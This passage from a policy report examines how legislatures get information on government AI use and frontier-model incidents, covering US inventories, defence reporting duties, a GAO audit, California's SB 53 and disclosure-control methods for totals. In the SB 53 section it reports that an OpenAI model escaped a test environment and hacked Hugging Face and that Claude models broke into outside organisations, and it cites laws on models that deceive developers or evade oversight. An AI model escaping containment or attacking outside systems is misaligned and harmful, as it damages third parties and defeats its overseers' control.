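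Neither rate is a very good measure of growth in AI use. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the increase, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much. NASA had started to count research and development projects that it used to leave out. The Department of Energy's total jumped in 2023 for a similar reason, fell in 2024, and rose by 330% in 2025.

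NASA's entries also exaggerate the apparent shift toward safer uses. High-impact uses made up 12% of the 2025 inventory, compared with roughly 16% in the two risk categories that the Biden administration used. NASA has only one high-impact use, and without its entries the share would be nearly 14%. The number of high-impact uses probably rose, from around 340 to around 430, but even that comparison is doubtful because the definition changed.

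The definition leaves agencies a lot of discretion. They decided that 110 uses OMB presumes to be high-impact were not, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studied the inventory at the Brookings Institution, called this test "extremely narrow". An immigration officer who reads an AI summary before rejecting an application could honestly say that the decision was the officer's own. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler suggests asking whether the AI plays any part in the decision. That test would be easier to apply, but many more systems would count as high-impact.

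Agencies can also revise the label later. The Department of Homeland Security updated its inventory months after the 3 April 2026 deadline for putting the required safeguards in place. Its border agency, Customs and Border Protection, downgraded a tool for checking travellers' identities, gave no reason and deleted the risk information it had entered, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. The department did explain a second downgrade, of a visa database. Requiring agencies to keep the old entry and justify the change would add almost no work.

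A yearly list also goes out of date quickly. The FBI disclosed 50 uses in January 2026, and later that year its chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, told a conference that it had 139 approved uses (FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026)). The FBI says the new approvals will appear in the next inventory, so the gap may only reflect timing. More worryingly, the FBI had not completed any of the required risk management for the nine high-impact uses it had disclosed and was already operating. The Justice Department then missed the April deadline.

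In an earlier review, Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) told 15 agencies to correct errors in their inventories. Even so, the inventory is Congress's best regular source on government use of AI. Its entries are itemised and name vendors, and they gave outsiders enough detail to notice the deleted risk information at the border agency.

### Britain and Australia

The United Kingdom uses a narrower list with more detail in each entry. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, mandatory for central government departments since 2024, requires them to publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. The record covers how the tool works, who supplied it, what data it uses, what part officials play in the decision and what risks the department has found. This is much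 closer to what a select committee needs to question a minister about a particular system.

Compliance with the standard has been weak. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025, nearly a year after publication became mandatory. The standard is government policy rather than statute, so a department that publishes late breaks no law. It also covers only tools that affect the public, which excludes much of the office software listed in American inventories, so the 33 records are not comparable with the thousands of uses reported there. Departments can also withhold information for reasons including national security.

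Under a policy that took effect in September 2024, each Australian government agency publishes a transparency statement on why it uses AI, in what kinds of work, and how it monitors the results. The defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The statement is general and doesn't have to list systems, so an agency can report that it uses AI for "service delivery" without disclosing which systems it runs or how many.

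The statements don't show how well departments control the AI they have, but members of the parliamentary inquiry of February 2025 could ask officials about this directly. If the members had also had an American-style list and British-style records for the riskiest systems, a later committee could have used them to check whether anything had improved.

### What defence law requires

Congress has added reporting requirements on military AI gradually, through annual defence bills, and most of these requirements concern autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review and approve a weapon before development if it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An example would be a drone that finds a military installation and fires on it without anyone confirming the target.

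The fiscal 2024 NDAA required the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees (the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses) when it changes its directive on autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2025 act added regular reports, until the end of 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed. Under section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act, the Pentagon must also report any waiver of the directive to the same committees, describe the weapon, explain the reason and state how long it expects the waiver to last. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) calls this a "small but critical step" and points out that the law does not limit what the Pentagon may waive.

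The reporting duty in section 1061 is well designed for its narrow purpose. A waiver is a definite event with a date and a responsible official, so the Pentagon cannot easily argue about whether there is anything to report. But the law does not require the Pentagon to report on systems that advise people instead of firing. The Pentagon's Maven system picks out objects in drone and satellite imagery and directs analysts to unusual activity. Palantir owns one version, the Maven Smart System, and licenses it to the Army. If a person decides whether to shoot, Maven is not an autonomous weapon under the directive, however much that person relies on it. A language model that summarises intelligence before a strike would fall outside section 1061 for the same reason.

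Other sections of the 2026 act require officials to collect information about such systems, mostly for use inside the government. According to Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1533 requires the Pentagon to set up a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including standards for performance, testing, security and compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles. Section 6602 requires the intelligence agencies' chief information and AI officers to identify commonly used AI systems that other intelligence agencies could reuse. Toh adds that the heads of the agencies must track how well their AI performs, including whether it is safe, fair and lawful.

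If officials carry out these duties properly, the intelligence agencies will have a catalogue of shared systems and the Pentagon will have test results in a common format. An intelligence or armed services committee could then ask for a summary of existing records, which is much easier than asking an agency to start counting. Toh worries that the duties could become a "box-checking exercise" because words such as "efficacy" and "safety" are so general. That seems right, and a committee would need to see the tests themselves, at least for a sample of systems, before it relied on a summary.

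Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill in autumn 2026 that would add reporting requirements for companies. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon would have 180 days to write rules for contractors with AI deals worth $100 million or more. The companies would report who has access to their models' weights, any thefts or sabotage, and cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being told to. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model. They would also certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

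These reports would be more current than anything in the civilian inventory, and they would include incidents. But they would go to the Pentagon and mainly cover how securely the companies build and store their models, so a committee could read all of them without learning which operations the military had used a model in. The $100 million threshold also needs a clear definition. In 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth "up to" $200 million each with four AI companies, and a company might argue that only money it has received counts toward the threshold. Senators often try to attach bills like this one to the NDAA, but congressional leaders had not released the final fiscal 2027 text by early December.

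### An audit of ten projects

The best public information about the Pentagon's AI projects comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. A Senate committee requested the review in 2024 in its report on the defence bill. The review examines whether the Pentagon follows its own policy on "responsible AI", which is based on six tenets in a 2021 memo. The tenets are non-binding guidance on matters such as governance, testing and monitoring. A 2022 plan turned them into 64 tasks.

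Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026. They were still collecting information and thought the real number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). In 2022, GAO found that the Pentagon's AI inventory left out classified activities. If the new count does too, it is missing some of the most important uses.

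Between 12 June and 14 August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, such as military services and defence agencies, about one project each. The projects included tools that identify targets automatically, process surveillance and support tactical decisions.

| Question about the project | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Do its requirements align with the responsible AI tenets? | Four said they did not |
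| Will someone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |

News reports differ on what the four respondents in the middle row meant. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story from National Public Radio, reports that the projects' requirements weren't "aligned" with the tenets. EconoTimes reports that no requirements matched them. Requirements that contradicted the tenets would be a serious problem, but a project might lack relevant requirements simply because it was new. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that some of the ten projects were at an early stage.

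Nearly every new weapon has some risk in operational use, so a careful team should find at least one. A committee reading the first row should therefore probably put its hardest questions to the four teams that found no risks, even though the six that identified risks may sound worse.

GAO warned that ten cases cannot show how common these answers are across the department. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random from the 378, four out of ten would fit a true share between about 12% and 74%. GAO did not pick them at random, so even that range could be wrong. The survey also relied on officials' accounts of their own projects and took place before January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy that put speed first.

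A small sample can still prove that a problem exists. In this review, three officials working on Pentagon AI projects did not know of any monitoring plan, so the Pentagon cannot tell Congress that every AI project has a known one. The sample can also help a committee choose its questions. Members could ask the Pentagon the same three questions about all 378 uses, and the answers would show how common the problems are.

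The department-wide findings do not depend on the sample. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished. The division responsible for the policy had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and its officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

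These staffing figures matter when designing a reporting duty, because if Congress required the Pentagon to itemise every AI use with its risks and incidents, this three-person division might well have to help collect the information.

### The classified agreements and the dispute with Anthropic

In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". Anthropic, one of the four companies with a 2025 contract, was not included. It had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Vincent reported in October that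 the dispute was still going on.

In February, The Wall Street Journal reported that the American military had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Later newspaper reports described its use in the American strikes on Iran. These accounts relied largely on unnamed sources and do not establish how much Claude's output influenced any particular decision.

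| What happened | When | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with four AI companies | 2025 | Pentagon announcement |
| Reported use of Claude in Venezuela | January 2026 | Newspapers, in February |
| Pentagon's count of 378 AI uses | February 2026 | Auditors' report, in October |
| Dispute over limits on Claude | Early 2026 | Press reports and statements by both sides |
| Agreements with eight companies | May 2026 | Pentagon announcement |

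The Pentagon announced its AI suppliers, but information about how it used their models came from other sources. The Pentagon may have briefed some members of Congress in confidence, before or after the operations. The public accounts do not show whether it did, so they do not prove that Congress knew nothing.

A letter of 21 September gives a little more evidence. In it, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons told defence officials that "recent events" had made them worry that agencies were putting fast adoption and experimentation ahead of "effective governance", according to Military Times. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) describes what appears to be the same letter as raising the possibility of faulty AI-assisted operations. Reed, Warner and Coons are the senior Democrats on the Senate panels for the armed services, intelligence and defence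 spending, so if any minority members received good regular reports on military AI, these three should have.

The senators may have written their public letter because they did not get those reports and had no better way to find out. Or they may have learned something in a classified briefing and used general language because they could not describe it. Either way, the rest of the Senate had only a vague letter to go on. None of the known NDAA duties clearly required the Pentagon to report the AI-assisted operations in the news, since a language model that helps with planning is not an autonomous weapon.

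A company that limits how its model may be used has a reason to ask what the customer is doing with it, and it may object in public, as Anthropic did in the dispute. The Pentagon's January strategy calls for models without company restrictions that could limit lawful military uses. This is a fair position, since elected officials, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces operate. But if the law is the only limit, legislators need to know how the models are used to judge whether the law is good enough. They will probably learn less from contractors than before, especially now that contractors must tell the White House about many requests from Congress.

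### What a report on government use could contain

The civilian inventory already has most of the fields a legislature would want, and Congress could adapt them for defence and intelligence.

| Field | In the civilian inventory? | What would make it more useful |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Yes, down to the bureau | For defence, the command that uses the system |
| Purpose | Yes | Categories that stay the same from year to year |
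| Supplier | Yes | The model's developer as well as the company that sold it |
| Spending | No | Money spent in the year, with a rule for AI sold inside other products |
| Risk class | Yes | A written reason for every downgrade |
| Waivers | In a separate report | The safeguard waived and an end date |
| Incidents | No | A shared definition and a count by severity |
| Scale | No | Number of users, or of decisions the system affects |

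The supplier field needs to name both the model's developer and any intermediary, because agencies often buy AI indirectly. Noyes said that the FBI gets access to models through its cloud providers, partly because buying directly is expensive. If a record named only the cloud company, a committee couldn't tell how much the FBI depended on one developer's model, which would matter if that developer had a security breach or a dispute like Anthropic's.

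Spending will be the hardest field to fill in. GAO examined 13 AI purchases by four agencies, including the Pentagon, and found that officials had trouble understanding the costs. A department may pay for AI as part of an office software subscription or by the amount of text it processes. Outside researchers can use contract records, as Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) does, but a contract's maximum value can far exceed what the agency spends. A report could start by giving the amount spent on products whose main purpose is AI and listing, without a figure, subscriptions that combine AI with other software. That would understate the total, but legislators could compare the figure from year to year.

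The report needs the scale field because a count gives every use the same weight. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, has up to 2 million users a week, and that perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department used AI before its launch. In an inventory, the platform could be a single entry, the same as a trial with five users. If the Pentagon closed ten small tools and moved everyone to GenAI.mil, the count would fall even if AI use grew.

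The number of users is also not enough, because a targeting tool with 50 users could matter far more than a chatbot with a million if a mistake could kill people. For systems that affect individuals, a better measure is the number of decisions, such as how many visa applications a tool screened in a year. For military systems, a committee might ask how many operations used the tool and whether anyone could act on its output without checking it. The answers would often be classified, but members would learn much more from them than from knowing whether the Pentagon had 378 uses of AI or 400.

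Agencies also have to agree on what counts as one use. An agency that uses one model for 20 tasks could report one use or 20, depending on whether it counts models or tasks. Counting tasks is better for oversight, because a model that is harmless in a press office can be dangerous in a command centre. The report should also give the number of separate models, so that legislators can see how many tasks would stop if one of them failed.

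For secret uses, Congress could adopt a rule like OMB's on waivers, which requires an agency that withholds a use to still publish how many of its uses have waivers. The Pentagon could publish the number of its uses in each risk class and the number with waivers or incidents, and give the committees the itemised list. It would have little reason to object to publishing a total, since its officials gave GAO the figure of 378 for a public report.

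## Combined totals when only a few companies report

Of the laws in force, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) comes closest to requiring an aggregate report on frontier developers. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents. The report covers only incidents, so legislators won't learn from it how much compute companies used or how many chips they bought. It will still be an early test of whether a total can be informative when only a handful of companies contribute and most readers can guess which ones.

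### What goes into California's report

Developers and members of the public file incident reports through a confidential portal on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the emergency office (Cal OES). A developer must file within 15 days of discovering an incident. The form asks for the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved a model the company was using internally. The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing reports from the public is optional. The yearly report includes only reviewed incidents, so it could omit one that only a member of the public reported.

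The definition of a critical safety incident will probably keep the totals very low. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term applies only to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

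Two widely reported events of summer 2026 might not qualify. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude models broke into three outside organisations. The office could properly leave both out unless someone was hurt or the models deceived their developers in the way the law describes. OpenAI has asked California to amend the law so that developers must monitor models for such break-ins during training and testing.

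The office must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law does not define "anonymized" or "aggregated", and it sets no minimum number of companies for a total, so the office has to decide how much detail is safe. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The decision about how much detail to include is a good example, because other states have copied the "anonymized" and "aggregated" wording.

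In addition to the totals, the Attorney General or the emergency office can send the Legislature individual incident reports, after "strongly" considering the same risks. The Attorney General must also send it a yearly anonymised summary of reports from employees who work on safety. The state's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature each year on whether to update the definition of a frontier model. That advice would be a good place to report the missing count of companies above the compute threshold.

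Outsiders should be able to see whether the incident report is late. The State of California's register of agency reports lists the report as first due on 1 January 2027 and every year after that, with no end date, and has columns for the filing date and a link. Commerce's yearly report to Congress on export licences has no such public record.

The total may omit some incidents. The law sets fines only for large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million), so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report faces no fine under it. The office can also let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, even one that doesn't require them to send anything to California. The state's count could then fall even if incidents were as common as before.

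### Similar reports elsewhere

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a report to legislators, starting in January 2028. It uses California's wording on anonymised totals and on what to exclude, but also lets the responsible office add any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, which could include counts based on compute. The Act names the report's recipients, who include the minority leader of each house and the ranking member of each of two technology committees, so the minority doesn't depend on the majority to pass it on. New York also fixed the gap in California's rule on federal equivalents by requiring developers that follow a federal rule to send the state copies of their incident reports at the same time.

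Illinois will start later, in January 2029. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the state's report to the General Assembly must be public.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a federal version. Developers would report incidents within 72 hours to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would send anonymised totals to Congress and the president every year from January 2028. The bill counts the theft of weights and the loss of control over a model even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably cover events like those of summer 2026. But it excludes information that would compromise a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". An official could use that exclusion to remove much of the explanation for an incident.

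The bill treats emergency orders differently. If the Secretary of Commerce orders a company to stop developing or using a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and both houses' Judiciary committees would receive the order within three days. They would also receive the Secretary's reasons and any technical assessment, with a classified annex if necessary, and a report on all such orders at least every six months. Itemised reporting makes sense here because an order is a use of government power and should be rare. But a committee that had only totals for incidents would struggle to tell whether the Secretary had failed to issue an order when one was needed.

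The federal report could replace the state ones. The bill would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting obligations on developers, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal incident reports, but the bill provides no reports to state legislatures. California's office might then have to write a yearly report on incidents that developers no longer had to disclose to it.

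In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give congressional leaders notices about individual incidents instead of totals. The Commerce Department would decide which models and developers the act covered, mainly by their capabilities. Those developers would have seven days to report a wide range of events, including a model's attempts to evade oversight, credible attempts to steal weights, and near misses in which only luck prevented harm. If a report presented an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the department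 would have 48 hours to inform ten people: the Speaker, the Senate majority leader, both minority leaders, and the chairs, but not the ranking minority members, of six committees.

The bill appears to contain a drafting mistake in its rule for less urgent cases. It gives Commerce 30 days to inform the same ten people, but as worded, this deadline applies only to supplemental reports. Congress would therefore hear about an ordinary incident only if the company later added to its first report. The bill also doesn't specify how much detail Commerce must give, and without a yearly total, members would have to keep their own count to see a trend. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) page shows that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in June.

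In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI has drafted a bill to ban AI systems that could overpower the armed forces, the police and the government. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would require designated suppliers of computing power to send the Home Secretary regular returns showing their total capacity and the share going to each large customer, but it would not require ministers to give Parliament a national total. The Home Secretary would also have to give Parliament a yearly report on international risks, including the worldwide availability and use of computing resources. Ministers could probably use the returns to prepare that report, since the bill allows the returns to be used for any function under it.

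The report could have a restricted annex. The bill lets the Home Secretary share this annex with foreign governments but does not name a parliamentary committee to receive it. That is probably an oversight, because another clause gives Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee the government's full emergency plans.

| Law or bill | First report | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
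| California, SB 53 | January 2027 | Legislature and governor | Incident totals |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2028 | Governor, leaders of both parties, senior members of two committees | Incident totals and other relevant information |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2029 | General Assembly, governor and the public | Incident totals |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | January 2028 | Congress and the president | Incident totals; emergency orders go separately to four committees |
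| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Within 48 hours for urgent cases | Ten congressional leaders and chairs | Notices of individual incidents |
| ControlAI's draft bill | Yearly after it becomes law | Parliament | International risks, including compute |

### How a total can give a company away

Disclosure control is the set of rules statisticians use to publish totals without revealing what any one respondent reported. They usually worry most about a competitor that contributed to the total, because that company can subtract its own figure and study what is left.

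When only two companies report, each can always work out the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total. If the total is 100 and one company reported 30, it knows that the other reported 70. For example, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's figure of 879,868 chips approved under licences for China covered two sellers, Nvidia and AMD. Even if the committee had published nothing else, AMD could have subtracted its own approvals to find Nvidia's exact number.

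The simplest protection is a minimum-respondent rule, under which an agency publishes a total only if enough companies contributed to it, usually at least three. This stops a company from subtracting its own figure from the total to get another company's exact figure, but it ignores the companies' sizes. A total of 100 made up of 97, 2 and 1 would pass, although anyone who knew which companies were in it could closely estimate the largest one's figure.

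Under a dominance rule, the agency withholds a total if the largest one or two companies account for more than a set share of it, such as 85% for the top two. The rule is easy to explain, but it can lead the agency to withhold totals that are fairly safe to publish. Suppose two companies have 45 each and several small ones share the remaining 10. The top two have 90%, so the agency would withhold the total. But if one of them subtracted its own 45 from the total, it would be left with 55, which is 22% more than its rival's true figure.

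The p% rule measures this error directly. Call the total X, the largest entry x1 and the second largest x2. The total is unsafe if:

X − x1 − x2 < (p/100) × x1

The left side is the combined figure for all companies except the two largest. If the second-largest company estimates the largest company's figure by subtracting its own from the total, its estimate will be too high by this amount. The rule requires that error to be at least p% of the largest company's figure. The agency chooses p, and a higher value gives more protection.

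Here are two invented totals with p set at 15:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 50, 30, 10, 6, 4 | 70, 22, 4, 3, 1 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Remainder after the two largest | 20 | 8 |
| Smallest safe remainder (15% of the largest) | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Second company's estimate of the largest | 70, or 40% too high | 78, or about 11% too high |
| Decision | Publish | Withhold |

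Each total is 100 and comes from five companies, so a minimum-respondent rule would treat them the same way. When only two companies report, the remainder is zero, so the total always fails the p% rule.

The rule needs to check only whether a total protects the largest company from the second-largest, because a total that does so protects every other company too. A smaller company estimating the largest company's figure would have less to subtract from the total, so its error would be bigger. If the largest company estimated the second-largest company's figure, its error would be the same amount as in the reverse case, but a bigger percentage of a smaller figure.

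The calculation assumes that competitors know nothing about the smaller companies, which is too optimistic for AI because companies announce their data centres and outside researchers estimate their chips. A stricter version assumes that each company can already estimate the others to within q%, and multiplies the remainder by q% before comparing it. In the first case, if the second company could estimate the three small ones to within 30%, its error would shrink from 20 to 6. The total had passed comfortably, but it would now fail because 6 is below 7.5.

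Commercial ties cause the same problem. A cloud company knows roughly how much computing power it rents to an AI developer. If the second company in the first case also supplied the third and fourth, it could subtract their 10 and 6 from the total as well as its own 30, and estimate the largest company's figure at 54, only 8% too high. An agency should treat companies that know one another's figures as a single respondent, so it has to ask about suppliers and owners as well as compute.

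Some of the proposals would also reveal whose figures are in the total. The FRONTIER Act requires a public list of large developers, and ControlAI's bill requires a public register of the designated suppliers. Both lists are useful for other reasons, but they make anonymity harder to preserve.

Incident reports need somewhat different rules because they count events, and the description of an event often makes the company easy to identify. If California reported that one model had left a test and attacked a site that hosts AI models, anyone who followed the news in 2026 would think of OpenAI, even though the report named no company. Adding the month or the type of incident would narrow the possibilities further. The office could publish a single yearly count by severity and save the descriptions for individual reports to the Legislature. That would protect companies, but members would learn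 very little from the count about how to prevent the next incident.

### Leaks through subtraction

Two totals can each pass the p% rule and still reveal one company's figure when someone subtracts one total from the other. Corrections can easily cause this. Suppose an agency publishes a total of 100, then receives a late return and publishes a corrected total of 112. If nothing else changed, the late company reported exactly 12.

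A table can reveal a withheld figure in the same way. If it gives 100 for all companies and 92 for American ones, readers can work out that the foreign figure is 8. The agency therefore has to withhold a second figure as well, even though that figure would be safe to publish on its own. In a table with only five or six companies, this can remove most of the detail that made the table worth publishing.

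Totals published under different legal definitions can also reveal a single company's compute. California defines a large developer by revenue above $500 million in a year. Under the Trahan summary of the FRONTIER Act, a company must have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over three years. Suppose a state and a federal agency used these two definitions to publish compute totals for the same year, and the groups differed only by one young company that spends heavily and earns little. Subtracting one total from the other would give that company's compute.

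Comparisons between years are less precise, but they can still show roughly how much capacity a newcomer has. If five companies had a combined 100 units of computing capacity last year and six have 130 this year, the newcomer has at most 30, provided that the others' combined capacity didn't fall. This works less well for figures that change quickly. Training compute grows so fast that the other companies' growth would usually obscure the newcomer's figure, but this would be much less of a problem with a quarterly count of chips.

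Legislators' requests can cause leaks. A member who has the yearly total might reasonably ask for the same figure without one group of companies, and comparing the two could reveal a single firm's figure. The agency therefore has to check each new total against everything it has already released, including replies to letters. It would be easier for the committee and the agency to agree on a few standard groups at the start and keep to them.

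### Why random noise works badly here

Some statistics offices add a small random amount to a figure before publishing it. If 10,000 companies each had 0.01 units, for a total of 100, a random error of about 0.01 would be enough to hide any one company's amount but too small to matter to anyone using the total.

In the second invented case, a single company has 70 of the 100 units. Adding or subtracting about 10 units would make its figure uncertain by roughly 15% and the total by 10%. That would be accurate enough for a legislator if the total was growing fourfold a year, but competitors would still know that the company had roughly 70. To leave them unsure whether it had 70 or only half as much, the agency would have to add or subtract around 35, and a true total of 100 could easily appear as 65 or 135.

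Differential privacy, the best-known formal version of this technique, is designed to hide whether a company is in the data. At one common setting, the average error is at least as large as the largest company's possible contribution, which is at least 70 here. A member of Congress could then see a fall from 170 to 30 when the true total hadn't changed. If the agency drew new random numbers each time it published the same total, readers could average the published figures and recover most of what it was trying to hide.

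### Other ways to publish

An agency that cannot safely publish an exact total has several other options. The table applies them to the second case, in which the largest company has 70 of the 100 units.

| Remedy | What readers would see | Cost to a legislator |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 75 to 150 | Cannot see moderate changes |
| Delay | 100, a year later | May have to decide before the figure arrives |
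| Index | 100 in the first year, then the change from it | Cannot compare the amount with a threshold or another country's figure |
| Count above a threshold | Two companies above 20 | Cannot tell how far above it they are |
| Consent | 100, if the largest company agrees | Depends on the company |
| Itemised annex | All five entries, for the committee only | Cannot use the figures in public |

Ranges suit compute well because it grows so fast. If each range were twice as wide as the one before (75 to 150, then 150 to 300), fourfold growth would move the total up two ranges, a clear change. From the range 75 to 150, the second company could conclude only that the largest and the small ones together had between 53 and 128. The agency should fix the ranges in advance, since a range centered on each year's total would reveal that total. Members would also have to remember that a rise from 149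 to 151 moves the total up one range, just as a doubling does.

If publication is delayed, competitors could still estimate the largest company's figure just as accurately, but they would have less use for it. That may be enough protection for compute totals, but the size of a customer's order from last year may still affect a negotiation. A delay can also be a serious problem for legislators. If an agency published figures for 2027 in January 2029, as a new Congress began, the members who had asked for them might no longer chair the committee or even hold a seat.

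An index sets the first year's total at 100 and shows later totals relative to it. This hides the actual amounts from competitors, but a leak or a good outside estimate of the first year's total would let them work out the rest. An index is therefore safer for a figure that outsiders can't easily guess. It also mostly follows the largest company. If the company with 70 doubled its capacity and the others' stayed the same, the index would rise to 170, and a legislator might think the whole industry was growing.

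A count of the companies above a threshold reveals at most whether each one has crossed it. This is enough for some legislative questions, such as how many companies a law would cover, and it avoids most arguments about whether a figure is commercially sensitive. The count no longer hides which companies have crossed the threshold if it is one, since everyone will guess the name, or if it includes every company on a public list. Publishing counts at many closely spaced thresholds would also narrow down the largest company's figure. Thresholds a factor of ten apart would leave a wide range of possible values.

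With consent, the agency can publish the exact total. In the second case, it would need only the largest company's consent. If that company subtracted its own 70 from the total, it would estimate the second company's figure at 30, which is 36% too high and therefore too inaccurate to reveal the real figure. However, a company can consent in good years and refuse in bad ones, leaving gaps in the years legislators would want to examine. Asking for consent for five years at a time would help, though some companies would then refuse altogether.

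A confidential itemised annex gives the committee each company's exact figure. Members could see, for example, that one company held 70% of the capacity, which may matter more to them than the total, and they could check that the public range was right. But they could not cite the figures in a debate, a restriction Senator Warren and Representative Meeks faced when they wanted to explain their worries about the first H200 licence.

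The public range and the confidential annex work well together, and an agency could produce both from the same returns. Chip sales have two main sellers, so an annex may be the only way to give legislators exact figures without the sellers' consent. It would also answer part of the complaint BIS made about published licence totals, because committee staff could see what each total combined. The committee would have to follow the same disclosure rules as the agency. If a member announced the combined figure for "everyone except the market leader", anyone could subtract it from the public total to get the leader's figure.

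## Trade secrets, classified information and who may see a report

Before an agency can send legislators a confidential annex, someone has to decide which figures belong in it and who may read it. Officials usually justify secrecy by citing harm to a company's competitive position, to national security or to an investigation. These harms concern different figures and last for different lengths of time, so if an agency marks a whole report "confidential" without giving a reason, nobody can tell when any of it could be released.

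### Which figures need protection, and for how long

A competitor would gain most from figures about a company's plans and customers, such as the date of a future training run or the price of a chip order. When Congress debated the secrecy of export records in 1979, a Senate committee did not want rivals to learn the value, parties and shipping date of a sale, according to the Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981). A total for several companies reveals none of these details if it passes the disclosure tests. Compute figures also lose their commercial value quickly. Training runs have been growing four- or fivefold a year, so a two-year-old figure for the largest run would be between a sixteenth and a twenty-fifth of the current one. The methods behind a run can stay valuable for longer, because an old technique may still work.

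National security is a good reason to hide which command uses a model, in which operations, and how well the model does on classified tests. It is a weaker reason to hide a count of AI systems, and Pentagon officials let auditors publish the Pentagon's count. American officials who classify a document normally set a date for declassifying it, often ten years ahead and in most cases no more than 25. A targeting method may need that much protection, but a ten-year-old count of AI systems would be mainly of historical interest, since ChatGPT has existed for less than half that time.

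While an investigation is open, officials have good reason to withhold the names of suspects, the evidence and the places inspectors plan to visit. They can usually publish the number of open cases without alerting a suspect, unless there is only one likely suspect. The need for secrecy mostly ends when prosecutors bring charges or close the case, so Commerce could publish, a year or two later, the entries it now leaves out of its yearly licensing report. It would have to keep a list of those entries and review it regularly.

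### The laws on publication

In the United States, the main legal risk to an official who reveals company data comes from the Trade Secrets Act. The U.S. Code's *§ 1905. Disclosure of confidential information generally* makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and confidential business data "to any extent not authorized by law". The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. An official might therefore hesitate to send Congress a spreadsheet of chip orders, but the Department of Justice accepted in 1981 that a request from a congressional committee acting within its jurisdiction counts as legal authority. It mentioned only committees, so a letter from an individual member would give the official much less protection.

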